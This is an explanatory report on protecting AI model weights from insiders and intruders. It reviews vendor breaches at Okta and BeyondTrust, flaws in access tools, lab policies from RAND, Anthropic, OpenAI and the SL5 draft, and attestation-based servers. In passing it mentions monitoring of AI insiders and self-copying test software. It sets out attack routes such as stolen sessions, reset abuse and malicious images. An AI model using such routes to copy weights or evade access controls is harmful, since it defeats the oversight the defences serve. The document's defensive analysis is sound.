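The known extent of the breach kept growing after Okta published its findings. *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) added that the intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of Okta's support system, many of whom were administrators. Investigators had recreated the intruder's report with its usual filters on, and only later noticed that the real download was much larger. According to the same update, 94 percent of Okta's customers required a second factor for administrators, so the list was especially useful for attacking the other 6 percent.

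Okta could have stopped the attack by using software to remove tokens from the recordings before support staff stored them, or by accepting the service account's password only from its own network. It chose to block personal Google profiles on work laptops and to offer customers a feature that makes administrators log in again if a session moves to a different network operator. The feature doesn't stop a thief who rents a server from the same operator, or malware on the administrator's own laptop. Okta also began limiting administrator sessions by default to 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity, which leaves a thief less time to use a stolen token.

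### BeyondTrust's key and the US Treasury

BeyondTrust was itself breached a year after it helped Okta find its intruder. Its Remote Support service lets a help desk see and control employees' computers over the internet. On 2 December 2024 the company saw unusual activity on one customer's copy of the service, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Three days later it confirmed that several customers were affected, suspended their copies and revoked the key the intruder was using.

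*BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports the company's final account of how the intruder got in. The intruder used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application, which BeyondTrust did not name, to reach a system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts. There the intruder found an infrastructure API key, a password for software, that also worked in the separate cloud account where BeyondTrust ran Remote Support. The intruder used this key to reset local passwords on customers' copies of the service and log in. The breach affected 17 customers.

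The US Treasury was one of them, and BeyondTrust told the department on 8 December. U.S. Treasury (2024) reported in a letter to the Senate that the intruder had overridden the service's security, reached "certain" employee workstations and opened unclassified documents. It attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. American Banker's *Chinese hackers accessed Yellen's computer in U.S. Treasury breach*, which carries reporting by Bloomberg, puts the scale at more than 400 laptops and desktops and more than 3,000 files, including material on national-security reviews of foreign investment. Those figures, from a Treasury report that Bloomberg saw, make the letter's "certain" look like an understatement. In January 2025, U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker whom it linked to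 the compromise.

The intruder came in through the vendor's service, so the breach required no mistake by Treasury staff, and using hardware keys for every login would not have stopped it. BeyondTrust could have reduced the damage by giving each customer's copy a separate key and by making the keys work only from its own servers. The Treasury's best protection would have been a control on its own machines, such as keeping the remote-support program off until the employee at the keyboard turned it on. The Treasury responded to the breach by taking the service offline.

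The same arrangement exists wherever a GPU cloud's support staff, or a vendor of cluster-management software, can open a session on a customer's nodes. That session may bypass the customer's vault, approval rules and session recorder entirely.

### Flaws in the gateways and vaults themselves

In all five cases the intruders mainly used working credentials. Access products also have programming errors that let attackers in without credentials. For these flaws, it matters whether attackers have used them or researchers have only described them.

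During its 2024 investigation, BeyondTrust found two flaws in its own products. The more serious, CVE-2024-12356, allowed command injection, where an attacker includes commands in a request and the server runs them. BeyondTrust's advisories didn't describe either flaw as under attack, but CISA added both to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. The Hacker News reports that the details of those attacks are not public. BeyondTrust found that the Treasury breach began in another company's software, so these two flaws may not explain it.

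BeyondTrust disclosed another critical flaw in February 2026. It affected Remote Support and the company's PAM gateway, Privileged Remote Access, and let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in. Attackers were using it within days, and CISA added it to the same list that month.

The flaws made public in the summer of 2025 are different, because they were disclosed without evidence of attacks. In June Teleport fixed an error that let a remote attacker bypass SSH authentication in its gateway. In August researchers at the security company Cyata published more than a dozen flaws in HashiCorp's Vault and in Conjur, a similar store of secrets from CyberArk. Someone with no valid login could combine several of the Conjur flaws to take control of the server. The worst of the Vault flaws also let an attacker run code on the server, but only from an account that already had considerable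 privileges. Both companies had released fixes by the time the researchers published.

A lack of known attacks is weak reassurance, because an attacker who controls a vault can read its secrets without disrupting anything and may be able to edit the log that would have recorded the access. After fixing a flaw of this kind, a cautious operator also replaces the secrets in the vault. On a large cluster that could mean thousands of passwords and keys, which is a good reason to practise the replacement in advance.

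A vendor can fix the copies it hosts before it announces a flaw, while customers who run their own copies have to install the update after attackers have read the announcement. But vendor hosting also exposed the Treasury to the theft of BeyondTrust's key. An operator that runs its own gateway can reduce the risk by making it reachable only from managed laptops, so that most people on the internet can't try to exploit a new flaw. It also helps if the nodes require a certificate from a CA that the gateway doesn't control.

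### Sessions, spare secrets and resets

Intruders used stolen sessions in several of these cases. The one at Okta used tokens. The one at LastPass first followed the developer into the company's systems after the developer had passed the login checks, and later used a cookie from the engineer's home computer. Stronger logins don't prevent this, because the theft happens after the login. Tying the session to a key that stays in the laptop's security chip does help. The website periodically sends the browser a fresh number, the chip signs it, and the website drops the session if the signature is missing. A thief with a copied token can't produce the signature from another machine. Malware on the laptop still can, so serious actions such as opening a checkpoint also need a new touch of the hardware key.

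Another recurring weakness is secrets stored outside the vault. LastPass's source code contained some unencrypted company credentials. Okta's service account password was saved in a browser, and Uber's administrators may have left theirs in a script. Carelessness is only part of the cause, since a script that fetches a password from a vault needs a credential of its own, just as a repair program does when it requests a certificate. Where a cloud provider can't vouch for the machine the script runs on, the script's account should be able to fetch only one particular secret. An attacker who obtained a script for rebooting GPU nodes could then still do damage by rebooting them, but couldn't use the script's account to fetch other secrets.

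Resets also undo good authentication. Twitter's attackers reset users' passwords through the support tool, and BeyondTrust's did it with the API key, so the strength of the old passwords made no difference. Administrators need resets too, since they lose hardware keys like everyone else, and an attacker who can talk the help desk into registering a new key doesn't need to steal the old one. Okta advised its customers to have help desks check a caller visually before resetting a privileged account, but the Department for Work and Pensions, as described earlier, no longer accepts a familiar face as proof because of deepfakes. For an administrator who can reach weights, an operator could require two colleagues to approve the reset, wait a day before activating the new key, and send a message to every address the company has for that person. The delay would be annoying, but others on the rota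 could cover for the administrator.

### Whether the tools concentrate risk

Critics of access tools can point to the scale of these breaches. One key gave access to 17 organisations, one service account exposed files from 134, and one engineer's vault led to the data of 1.6 million people. If each customer had managed its own passwords, no single theft could have exposed so many.

Defenders of the tools reply that scattered credentials leak more often and that fewer people notice. The same cases give them some support. Most of the break-ins began with a credential outside any well-guarded store: a contractor's password on an infected device, a password in a personal browser profile, an access key on a server. The companies also had trouble explaining these leaks. Uber could say only that the attacker had "likely" bought the password, and Okta gave only the "most likely" route. LastPass never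 found out how the intruder got into the developer's laptop, partly because the intruder had hidden their tracks and partly because of the timing of a scheduled system upgrade. By contrast, Okta could eventually list every support file the intruder opened because one central system had logged them, although nobody looked at the right entries for 14 days.

Which side is right depends partly on what a company stands to lose. Suppose it keeps administrators' credentials in 40 places, each with a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year and each giving access to a fortieth of its systems. On average, it loses 1 percent of its systems a year. The critics are right if it then moves all the credentials into one vault with a 5 percent yearly chance of compromise, because the average loss rises to 5 percent and a single compromise exposes every system at once.

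Now suppose that each of the 40 credentials can reach a copy of the model weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the company loses the weights if any of the 40 leaks. If the leaks are independent, the chance of that is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 percent

a year, against 5 percent for the vault. The percentages are invented, and no real vault replaces every stray credential, but the reasoning holds for a wide range of values. Concentration is a much better bargain for a secret that exists in many copies than for 40 separate systems.

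Putting everything behind one tool is still a poor idea. Someone who takes over a vault that holds the credentials for the GPU nodes, the log server and the CA can steal the weights and erase the evidence. A company could keep a second, smaller vault with its own administrators for the systems that hold weights, and a third for the logs. It could also go further and use a store whose operator can't decrypt the contents, as LastPass does for its customer vaults. That works for a secret a person retrieves now and then, but not for a PAM system that logs in on the engineer's behalf, because the system needs the password in usable form.

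Counting breaches can't settle the argument. Most public cases come from companies that had to tell customers or regulators, or whose attackers boasted, and a company that loses an SSH key from a laptop may never know it. The number of published flaws depends on how many researchers look for them, and products that guard other systems attract a lot of attention. Bradbury says the 134 customers were less than 1 percent of Okta's total, but that only measures how far one intrusion spread. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many organisations use vaults and gateways, how many don't, and how many in each group had a break-in over the same period, including unannounced break-ins.

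## What AI laboratories have adopted since 2023

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how they limit their own staff's access to model weights. Both companies describe just-in-time grants with a second approver. They say much less about the root access that engineers need to repair a node.

### The first public designs

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that advanced AI systems need two-party control. Nobody would have persistent access to production-critical environments, and an engineer who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. Anthropic wanted this to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model, which on a cluster would include the GPU nodes, the scheduler and the storage servers. It thought that even a new laboratory without a large company's resources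 could do this.

Anthropic also proposed that governments make two-party control a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Anthropic expected this condition to work much like a general regulation, because many laboratories rent their computers from US cloud providers. At the time, Anthropic was still putting the controls in place itself.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a system that the company said was already running. Its research clusters used Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, and staff requested access through an internal service called AccessManager. The service sent each request to the approvers named in a policy, which could be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage that held model weights required multi-party approval, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed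 them.

OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager, because people who can't find the right role tend to end up with a broad one. A user searches for a resource, and the model suggests specific roles that grant access to it. The model could suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relies on the user to check it when making the request, and on an approver to check it again if the policy requires approval. The approver's check is useful only if approvers don't assume a role is suitable because the model suggested it.

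OpenAI's approval rule covers storage, but weights also exist elsewhere, including in the memory of GPU nodes. OpenAI describes no equivalent rule for root access to those nodes. It does say that Kubernetes policies limit container privileges and that the research network blocks connections to outside addresses not on an approved list. It also says that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate, but doesn't say how many exceptions it has made.

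### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels that can be used to judge such measures. Each level is designed to stop more capable attackers than the one below and includes all the lower levels' measures. RAND says the levels are for calibration and are not a standard, so no company can hold a certificate for level 3. The table shows the measures RAND asks for to control access to weights and protect against insiders.

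| Level | Attackers it should stop | Access to weights | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of which account opened the weights and when | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Only relevant employees, though that can mean a whole development team; copies only on servers; records that nobody can edit | Regular training, with extra training on configuration errors for SREs and others who affect the weights' security |
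| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces instead of direct reading; no access for third-party services | Background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies | Isolated machines, reached only through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code | A formal reliability programme for people with direct access, and occasional integrity tests |
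| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | In one of two options, a completely isolated network, where several people approve anything that leaves | Builds on the measures at level 4 |

Level 3 would change administrators' work the most. RAND offers three ways to let people work with weights without being able to copy them freely. They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. They can run any code on a server that limits its total output, which RAND restricts to at most 100 people. Or they can work in a room with no network connection and no way to carry storage devices in or out, which RAND restricts to 50 people. Certifying a function is difficult because even one that returns a single weight could let a user copy the model by running it billions of times.

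These limits apply to every interface to every copy of the weights, so an ordinary root login on a node running the model would break the level 3 rules even if a colleague had carefully approved it. Each full authorized copy, for example to open a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

At level 3, RAND also requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. At level 4, it adds a delay, for example 24 hours, before a change to the code that controls access to the weights can take effect. Without the delay, an intruder who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The delay gives others time to notice and block the change, so it is one of the few measures on the list that also helps against two dishonest colleagues.

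Even at level 3, RAND relies partly on people noticing odd behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of stealing information, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. Nobody had noticed anything in the rest, and the figure excludes thieves who were never caught.

### Anthropic's second approver

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had not used before. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but applied them as a precaution because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls the company introduced.

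An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. The security team also has less to watch when few people have access at any moment.

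This claim is narrower than the 2023 proposal, which covered every system around a frontier model. Anthropic doesn't say whether a root login to repair a node running the model goes through the same procedure.

Anthropic also introduced what it called preliminary limits on how much data can leave the environments that hold weights. It expected eventually to set them low enough that an intruder who had broken through most other defences would still find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. It says the work helped immediately, because setting limits forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

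Company devices also run only approved programs. This would stop much of the malware that steals administrators' passwords, as long as administrators can't work from home computers, as LastPass's engineer did. Some code changes need additional reviews, and Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles. RAND's level 3 calls for a security team of at least 5 percent of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger, so Anthropic met the 5 percent threshold only if the adjacent roles count.

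Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work, so its controls, like OpenAI's, had exceptions and bypasses. It doesn't say who could use them.

### Sophisticated insiders

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights, including criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and states making untargeted attacks. It also covers "basic" insiders, whom a footnote defines as employees with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access, and anyone whom a state has compromised.

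"Sophisticated" here refers to an insider's access, not their skill. A new engineer on the repair rota for the GPU nodes is a sophisticated insider, while a talented hacker in the sales department is a basic one. Because the standard excludes sophisticated insiders, it largely leaves out the people who run the cluster. Every administrator would stay out of scope even if Anthropic replaced their standing root access with two-hour just-in-time grants, because they could still request access.

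Anthropic says it excluded the most capable state attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the harm they could do. That reason is weaker for excluding an administrator, who could sell the weights to a criminal or terrorist group that the standard does cover.

The exclusion means that Anthropic did not claim its measures were good enough to stop a dishonest administrator, although one would still have to persuade or deceive a second person. The company committed to strengthening the measures, and when it announced them, it named protection against more sophisticated insider threats as one of the areas it would continue to improve.

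### Staff at the cloud companies

Anthropic's models run in other companies' data centers, which led to a dispute on a public forum about whom the definition covers. A critic pointed out that, read literally, it includes data-center managers and executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they have some access to machines that process the weights. The standard would then exclude many people outside Anthropic, some of them at competitors.

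An Anthropic employee replied that they had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights. They didn't think thousands of people at the partner companies had such access, and expected the definition to cover more people inside Anthropic than outside it. They had asked colleagues why the policy used different words, but still didn't know. On this reading, Anthropic has to be highly protected against a data-center technician without authorization.

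The critic doubted that Anthropic met the standard and argued that it was therefore breaking its own policy. The employee had the impression that the company did meet it, but added that the judgement wasn't theirs to make and that they didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Another participant argued that standing next to a server doesn't give someone access to it, and that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can reach a customer's data. The critic answered that current hardware can't withstand a capable team with unlimited physical access.

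The definition refers to access to systems, not to authorization, which supports the critic's reading of it. RAND wrote in 2024 that the confidential-computing features of GPUs, which encrypt data while a program uses it, did not protect against physical attacks. This supports the critic's view of what a well-equipped team could do with a server, but it is weaker evidence about whether the team could do it without the cloud company noticing.

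Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval of access to deployed models. It doesn't explain how it confirms that they do. For an outsider, this missing explanation matters more than the definition, because a customer without access to a cloud company's logs can't easily check the company's administrators.

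### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind the ASL-3 standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The summary of those plans doesn't mention two-party control, and it says that specifics may change as long as the measures remain equally robust.

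The policy is more ambitious about AI systems that could automate AI research. For these, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activity in one place and use AI to search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It also plans research projects on unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched these projects. This is an early step and doesn't show that any of the defences work yet.

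The strictest rules on administrators appear only in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says a developer of such systems should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require restricting or monitoring everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical employees. It would also mean security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

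Its reason is that if careful developers paused to build stronger protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is stronger for level 4, which would slow research considerably, than for extra controls on its most privileged administrators, because a company could apply those controls to a few dozen people without pausing anything.

Anthropic now also publishes redacted Risk Reports, which explain the dangers it sees in its models and the measures it has taken. It aims to have independent outsiders review them. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to request these reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for the company to pick a friendly reviewer. But a reviewer can find a report's reasoning sound without testing whether an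 administrator could copy the weights.

### OpenAI's framework and the law

OpenAI's more recent account, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the safety framework that the company publishes under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It is also the public summary of how OpenAI follows the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A false statement in the framework could cause OpenAI more trouble than one in a blog post, which is a reason to give it more weight.

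OpenAI's framework groups its security measures under four headings. For unreleased model weights, OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, with multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples. For interfaces to the weights, it limits access to authorized staff, reviews their permissions regularly and restricts the rate of access. For insider threats, it screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. The last heading covers tests and audits of these measures.

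Some of the framework's wording is loose. OpenAI says that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access to these interfaces. The framework doesn't repeat the 2024 statement that grants expire, though they could still do so, since OpenAI describes the list as incomplete. A reader could reasonably expect multi-party approval for unreleased weights, but the framework doesn't specify which actions need it or how many people can approve them.

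OpenAI will assess the framework itself at least once a year. It says that if it finds it has not followed the framework as the EU code requires, it will write a plan to correct the problem.

Google's June 2026 account of its production services is more specific than either company's documents, and explains what engineers use instead of a shell. But it covers Google's services in general, and doesn't establish which controls apply to the clusters that train its AI models.

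### A draft standard for level 5

The most demanding proposal is Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' (2026) *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft (version 0.1) of what RAND's fifth level would require. They work with the SL5 Task Force, which brings together people from several laboratories, data-center operators, chip companies and national-security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, but note that this doesn't mean those people endorse the whole draft.

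The group wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore focuses on preparations that take years, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Each laboratory would decide which of its models need this protection.

For those models, Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to approve critical operations. Software would enforce this, or the laboratory would split a cryptographic key between them. The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. Staff at the lowest level go through baseline checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, investigators interview the employee and the employee's references. Staff at level 5, called custodians, also accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving.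 At least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights must be a custodian.

The same rules apply to physical access. Only custodians may enter the area that holds the protected network without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. An engineer or manufacturer's technician who came to replace a network card would need a custodian alongside for the whole visit. Keeping two people on site round the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. A laboratory with several sites would need many more, which conflicts with the aim of keeping the number of trusted people small.

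Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding environments inside the most protected machines and allow only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. This would presumably rule out attaching a debugger to a stalled training run. They also want GPUs that can keep their memory private from the server they are installed in, so that someone with root on the server couldn't read the weights. Current commercial products don't fully meet these requirements, and their makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks, which adds some support for the critic in the cloud dispute.

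Vetting is the draft's weakest point. The draft says it is unclear whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and that laboratories may need the government's help. It recommends dual authorization partly because of this doubt. The NSA's experience suggests caution about dual authorization too, since the agency had government vetting and still couldn't reliably put two-person access into practice.

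### Promises, practice and outside checks

The table lists separately what the laboratories and the SL5 group have promised or proposed, what the laboratories say they do, and what outsiders have examined.

| | Promised or proposed | Said to be in place | Checked by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: approval for access | Two-party control for all systems around frontier models (2023) | Security key, justification, second approver and expiry for access to weights (2025) | Auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements |
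| Anthropic: limits on outgoing data | Limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult | Preliminary limits (2025) | No separate result reported in 2025 |
| Anthropic: insiders who can reach weights | Central logs of AI development, searched by AI (2026) | Second approver, but no claim to stop a dishonest insider (2025) | External review of Risk Reports planned |
| OpenAI: approval for access | Yearly assessment of its framework | Multi-party approval and expiry for storage with weights (2024); multi-party approval for unreleased weights (framework) | A security consultancy tested the research environment; OpenAI gives no findings |
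| OpenAI: insiders | Yearly assessment of its framework | Screening, training and monitoring | Audits of the wider security programme |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Two approvers, five sensitivity levels and two people on site | Nothing yet; a draft for 2028 or 2029 | Nothing yet |

The last column is the weakest. Both companies have passed SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and both hold ISO 27001 certificates for how they manage information security. These checks make it less likely that the access rules are written down but not followed. But a company largely chooses which controls a SOC 2 auditor examines, and neither scheme is designed to test whether an administrator could steal a model.

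The tests the companies commission come closer. OpenAI had a consultancy attack its research environment, and Anthropic says it regularly hires outside teams to simulate attacks. Neither says whether the attackers started with an administrator's account. If an outsider fails to break in from the internet, that is little evidence that the controls would stop someone who already has permission to request access.

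At level 3, RAND asks for a test in which an outside team receives employee credentials, the system's design and its code, and then tries to get the weights out. At level 4, RAND also wants software inside the protected environment that continually tries to copy itself to the internet, to check that the isolation still works. A laboratory could publish the results of these tests without revealing how its defences work. It would need to say what access the testers started with, whether they obtained a usable copy of the weights, and how long the security team took to notice.

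## Servers built without an administrator login

A rule about who may log in to a server has to hold every time, because anyone who gets past it can log in. Some companies now build servers with no login. They leave out the software that provides a shell, so even an engineer with a fault to repair, a colleague's approval and a hardware key can't open one.

### Nitro

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says that nobody can log in to the host servers of its Nitro System or read the memory of customers' virtual machines on them. In the conclusion of its paper on the system's security design, AWS says that every new type of virtual machine since the beginning of 2018 has used Nitro.

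AWS staff can maintain a host only through a limited set of management calls, none of which returns customer data. The system authenticates, authorizes and logs each call. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that a single hardened service listens for commands, carries them out and returns the results, and that both ends check the parameters. In normal operation, no component opens an outgoing connection. Google's safe proxies also offer a fixed list of operations, but some Google teams can still get a shell in an emergency, which AWS says even its most privileged staff can't do.

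Because these servers have no administrator login, AWS can't debug a production host in place. When a subtle fault needs more investigation, its engineers have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS says such cases are rare, but that it has to test more thoroughly before each release because of this design.

In late 2022 AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review the architecture, and *AWS Nitro System API & Security Claims* (Redford, 2023) announced the public report. NCC Group examined AWS's claims about the design of the management calls and the processes for developing and running them. According to AWS, NCC Group found no gaps in the design. That is good evidence that AWS didn't plan a hidden login, but weaker evidence that every host runs as designed or that the code has no exploitable flaws. AWS (2026) also cites legally binding limits on staff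 access in its service terms and a newer isolation component that it says is mathematically proven correct.

The design also covers machines with GPUs and Amazon's own AI chips (AWSInsider, 2024). It would therefore stop an AWS engineer from reading the weights on a cluster that Lind's company rents, but it wouldn't stop Lind, who has root inside the company's virtual machines. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to build machine images that keep their own staff out too and can prove to another computer what software they contain.

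### Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that reliability engineers can usually open a remote shell during an outage, and that it is exceptionally difficult to limit what they do there. An engineer backing up a live server could copy users' data by accident.

Apple's nodes have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and nobody can switch on developer mode. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a node. If those don't explain a fault, an engineer can't add another log line to the running machine.

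On an ordinary server, an administrator could install the missing tools. Apple prevents this by letting a node run only programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list, and nobody can change it while the node is running. The Secure Enclave also chooses a new random encryption key for the data disk at every restart, so anything a program left there becomes unreadable.

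Users can check some of this for themselves. Apple records a measurement of each production release, a hash that identifies its exact contents, in a public append-only log. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only nodes that can prove they run a logged release can read it. A dishonest Apple engineer who wanted to copy requests would therefore have to get a malicious release signed and logged, and couldn't remove it from the log unnoticed. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind each entry, so a malicious release could do a lot of harm before outside researchers could inspect it.

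Apple designed the system to protect users' data rather than the model. An AI laboratory could protect weights in much the same way by replacing the phone with a key service that releases the key to the weights only to approved software.

### From measured start-up to decrypted weights

In remote attestation, a machine proves what it is running. Suppose Lind has root on the host gpu-0412, where her company runs its model in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

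Measurement begins at start-up. Before each piece of software runs, the system calculates its hash and combines it with the measurement so far:

*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*s*ᵢ))

Here *s*ᵢ is the piece of software, *H* means hashing and ‖ means joining, as in the hash-chained logs described earlier. Changing any piece changes the final value, and software that has already started can't reset that value.

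The processor then signs a report containing the final measurement. *πCreds* (2026) describes how the manufacturer embeds the signing key in the device. The report normally includes a random number from the key service, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It normally also includes a new public key, whose matching private key exists only in the virtual machine's encrypted memory. The GPU signs its own report with a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip.

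The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with its list of approved software. If both checks pass, it encrypts the key for the weights with the new public key and sends it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and loads them onto the GPUs over an encrypted link. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a verification service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence together before the virtual machine gets any secrets.

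Lind can still copy the weights file from storage or dump the host's memory, but she gets only encrypted data. If she adds an SSH server to the virtual machine's image, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the key. She can also switch the machine off, which attestation does not prevent.

This protection depends on the approved image having no login, because the encryption doesn't keep out root inside the virtual machine. The image must also refuse requests from Kubernetes to start a shell in a container. Attestation usually happens only once, at start-up, so it won't detect a later exploit of the running program. If the company removes a faulty image from the approved list, it must also restart the machines that already have the weights.

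OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, so that only the GPUs of authorized parties could decrypt them. OpenAI said the technology was at an early stage and didn't expect it to be flawless. Google has since offered its Gemini models to run on customers' own premises, on NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing. IT-Online reports that this protects the model as well as the customer's data. The offer shows that Google will put a valuable model on servers that other people run, but not how well the protection would withstand a determined attack by them.

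### What GPU encryption covers and costs

Confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation covers up to eight GPUs in one server and encrypts the links between them. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends it to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat.

The measured performance overhead of confidential computing varies a great deal. Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai has an interest in the technology, compared the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a single older GPU that had to keep swapping models in and out of memory.

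| Test | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid: serving with tuned software | Four or eight B200 GPUs | 1.5 to about 3 percent less output |
| Asad and Grunseid: serving with standard software | One B200 GPU | 34 to 39 percent less output |
| NVIDIA: serving with tuned software | B300 server | 1 to 7.5 percent less output |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues: serving with model swapping | One H100 GPU | 31 to 41 percent less output |
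| Asad and Grunseid: training | Eight B200 GPUs | Steps take 11 to 13 percent longer, or 24 percent with 8-bit numbers |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that level. Still, preventing host administrators from accessing the weights is worth losing a few percent of performance.

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and the delays come from moving commands and data. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the CPU took about 12 microseconds longer. Software that bundles many commands avoids most of this delay. In one test, data moved from CPU to GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. This hardly matters if the weights stay on the GPU, but it explains why swapping models takes so long.

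Training across many servers is a harder case. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential computing blocks this on the hardware Asad and Grunseid tested, so data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. They didn't measure the effect. Reflection's training run would need 86 of the new racks, so its GPUs would still exchange a lot of data over the network. A new standard, TDISP, would let network cards join the protected area, but the tested hardware doesn't support it yet.

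Jang says in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, don't yet support confidential computing. Jang also says that Anthropic uses TPUs along with Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. An administrator who controls where jobs run could move a model to the least protected chips, unless the key service blocks the release of the model's weights to those chips.

### Who approves the image, the firmware and the key policy

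Attestation proves which software is running, but not that it is harmless. An engineer who builds the image could add a hidden login before anyone measures it. If the approver doesn't notice, every node will pass attestation with the login in place. NVIDIA's claim that its technology prevents even a system's builders from looking at users' conversations is true only as long as the builders can't get a malicious image approved.

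Reviewing images is a smaller job than approving logins. A company that releases one image a week reviews 52 a year, compared with 4,160 access requests in the earlier example. Each review covers much more, including an operating system and the program that runs the model, but reviewers can concentrate on what has changed since the last release. A second team can also rebuild the image from the reviewed code and check that the hash matches.

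The approved list needs similar protection, because anyone who can edit it can add their own image. Private Cloud Compute has an advantage here because the user's own phone makes the check, while a laboratory would run the nodes, build the images and operate the key service itself. The laboratory could give these jobs to separate teams, require two of them to sign any change to the list, and send every change to an outside auditor. RAND's proposed 24-hour delay for sensitive code changes would also suit this list. The laboratory also needs a backup of the weights' key, and anyone who steals that backup can decrypt a copy of the weights without attestation. Splitting the key among several people makes this theft harder.

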